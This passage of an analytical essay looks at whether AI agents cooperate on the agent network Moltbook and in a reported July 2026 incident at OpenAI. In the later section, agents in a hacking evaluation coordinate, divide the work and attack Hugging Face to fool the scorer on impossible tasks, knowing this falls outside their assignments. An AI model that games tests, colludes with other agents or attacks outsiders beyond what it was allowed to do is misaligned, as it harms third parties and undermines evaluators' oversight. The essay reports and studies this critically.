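- The pooled share, which combines all agents' pairs of neighbours before counting how many are linked, was 0.043.

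The ceiling fan network from the mathematical results shows how this can happen. Suppose a hub has 100 leaves, and each leaf is also linked to one other leaf. Every leaf has a clustering coefficient of 1, while the hub's is about 0.01. The average is 0.99, but the pooled share is only 0.03, because almost all the pairs of neighbours in the network are pairs of the hub's neighbours.

Hou and Ji give the formula for the pooled share in their methods section. That share was low in Holtz's data from two days earlier. Hou and Ji also counted patterns among groups of three agents in a sample of 5,000 and found that closed triangles were less common than in rewired networks, which seems to conflict with their clustering result.

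Sampling also affects the clustering coefficient. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, found an average of only 0.109, using 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. A small sample misses many of the links that would complete a triangle. If it includes each link with a probability of 20%, then a triangle with two sides in the sample will be missing its third side four times out of five.

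Even the higher figures would be weak evidence about cooperation. Triangles helped on a lattice because neighbours met repeatedly and copied those who earned more, but on Moltbook three single comments can form a triangle without repeated contact.

### Whether agents answer one another

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook has the form of a social network but little of its function. About 60% of posts received no comments. Among posts that did, 91.4% of authors never commented in their own thread, and 85.6% of threads contained no replies to comments. The first comment typically arrived within a minute. An automated classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they responded to.

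Few agents stayed long enough to build a relationship. Of those that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had stopped doing so at least two days before the end of the study. Strategies such as tit-for-tat and Out-for-Tat respond to a partner's past behaviour, so they can do little when agents rarely meet again.

The platform's instructions explain much of this behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to compare activity before and after each change to the instructions. On 8 February, Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and the average number of posts and comments they made on their first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0. On 14 February, it told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community, and such posts fell by 83%.

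These comparisons have no control group, and other things changed at the same time. For example, the total number of posts also fell after 14 February, so cryptocurrency's share of the main community declined only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Still, the size and timing of the changes suggest that agents mostly did what was on their checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues say this is why agents commented so often but rarely voted, since the checklist included commenting but not voting.

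The agents in these studies had little of the repeated two-way contact on which reciprocity depends. An agent that doesn't reply is not necessarily defecting, because replying doesn't reduce an agent's own payoff, although its owner may pay for the computing, and an unanswered author doesn't clearly lose anything. None of the studies measured what one agent gave up to benefit another, so they can't show whether these agents would give something up to help another.

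### Warnings without sanctions

Agents could also support cooperation by enforcing norms. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for norm enforcement in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classified the 18.4% of posts that contained words such as "use", "run" or "should" as "action-inducing", and comments that contained phrases such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" as norm enforcement. Norm enforcement was proportionally more common in comments on action-inducing posts than in comments on other posts.

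The result is suggestive, but keywords can't distinguish a rebuke from agreement. A comment supporting a post about how agents should protect their passwords might well say that the alternative is unsafe. Manik and Wang's data are also probably missing most of the discussion, since they contain about one comment for every seven posts, while the snapshot used by Li and colleagues contains about four comments per post. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent carried out the instructions, so they can't tell whether warnings prevented anything.

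*MoltNet* (2026) examined how agents reacted when others flooded communities with commands for creating a cryptocurrency token. At least one complaint appeared in 21 of 30 flooded communities that discussed these posts, and in 30 of 60 communities that discussed them without being flooded. Some agents therefore objected to conduct that had not affected their own community, which is the closest the Moltbook data come to showing agents protecting outsiders. However, a single complaint was enough for a community to be counted, and complaining takes very little effort.

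Agents on Moltbook almost never used downvotes, the sanction built into the platform. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments, and found that spam and leaked passwords stayed online. This doesn't contradict Manik and Wang, because warnings can be more common on some posts than on others and still be rare overall. But the lack of downvotes suggests that disapproval on Moltbook had few consequences. Unlike the fines in the earlier example, an occasional critical comment is unlikely to outweigh what an agent gives up by behaving responsibly.

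Some warnings may also come from the agents' owners. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes operating rules that require an agent to treat other agents with caution, ignore instructions in their posts and check that its own posts are safe. An agent following such rules from its owner might appear to have learned a norm from its neighbours.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

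Agents at OpenAI cooperated far more closely than those on Moltbook, even though the company had meant to isolate them from one another. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents behaved. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR's.

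About 1,200 agents made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside AI company. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

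The agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and developed conventions for pausing or vetoing it. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. This agent was a hub that influenced others by organising them rather than by earning more.

Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments so that the rest of the group could learn from the results. According to METR, some of these agents believed they had already ruined their own chances of passing. If so, they sacrificed less than it appears. An agent that expects a 2% chance of passing gives up only one twenty-fifth as much as one that expects a 50% chance.

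Others seem to have hesitated. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) describes a case from METR's account in which an agent at first doubted whether an experiment was worth its remaining running time. Other agents kept encouraging it, and it eventually carried out the experiment, which effectively ended its run. Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations for such behaviour:

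- Developers train models to be agreeable, which may make them easy to persuade.
- Models learn from human writing that is full of examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice.
- Some training methods reward a group of agents for a shared result.

Rubin presents these as hypotheses, and the incident can't decide between them.

These agents cooperated even though any of them could reach any other, which is the worst setting for cooperation in the donation game. The likely reason is that most of what they did was not a donation game. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, including the one that found it, and sharing a discovery took little effort. The agents also ran on a small number of models, so many of them were likely to respond to the same message in the same way. Because they had a common goal and could share discoveries easily, they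 didn't need a special network structure to cooperate.

The agents also acted irresponsibly towards outsiders. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Hugging Face, as an outsider, had no way to reward restraint. Cooperation probably made the harm worse, because METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone.

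The figure of 700 out of 1,200 doesn't measure how willing agents were to join. The vast majority of the group's agents that were active during the attack took part, so many of the other 500 may have been inactive at the time. The group was also not a random sample of the tens of thousands of agents, since many of its members were already trying to cheat when they found the others. METR relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the records, and describes those tools as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from its data.

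### Telling influence from similarity

Neither case had a comparison group of similar agents with different links. Comparing the two cases doesn't isolate the effect of the network either, because the agents also differed in their models, tasks and length of stay.

Linked agents may behave alike because one influenced the other, because their similarity led them to link, or because something outside the network affected both. On Moltbook, the shared checklist is an obvious outside cause. In mid-February, many connected agents stopped promoting cryptocurrency at about the same time. A researcher who saw only posts and links could have mistaken the effect of a new instruction for a norm spreading between neighbours.

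Identical messages are equally ambiguous. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others and that seven templates accounted for 16.1% of all messages. Agents may have copied one another, but a few people programming accounts to send spam would produce the same pattern.

It is also uncertain how many Moltbook accounts agents controlled. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report that a security flaw had exposed weak or absent checks on whether a person or an agent was operating an account. Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a hybrid of people and AI because people write the agents' prompts and set their goals.

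The operator of such a platform could separate influence from these other causes by adding a new instruction to the checklists of a randomly chosen half of the agents. If the remaining agents changed their behaviour more when more of their neighbours had the new instruction, that would be good evidence of influence through the network.
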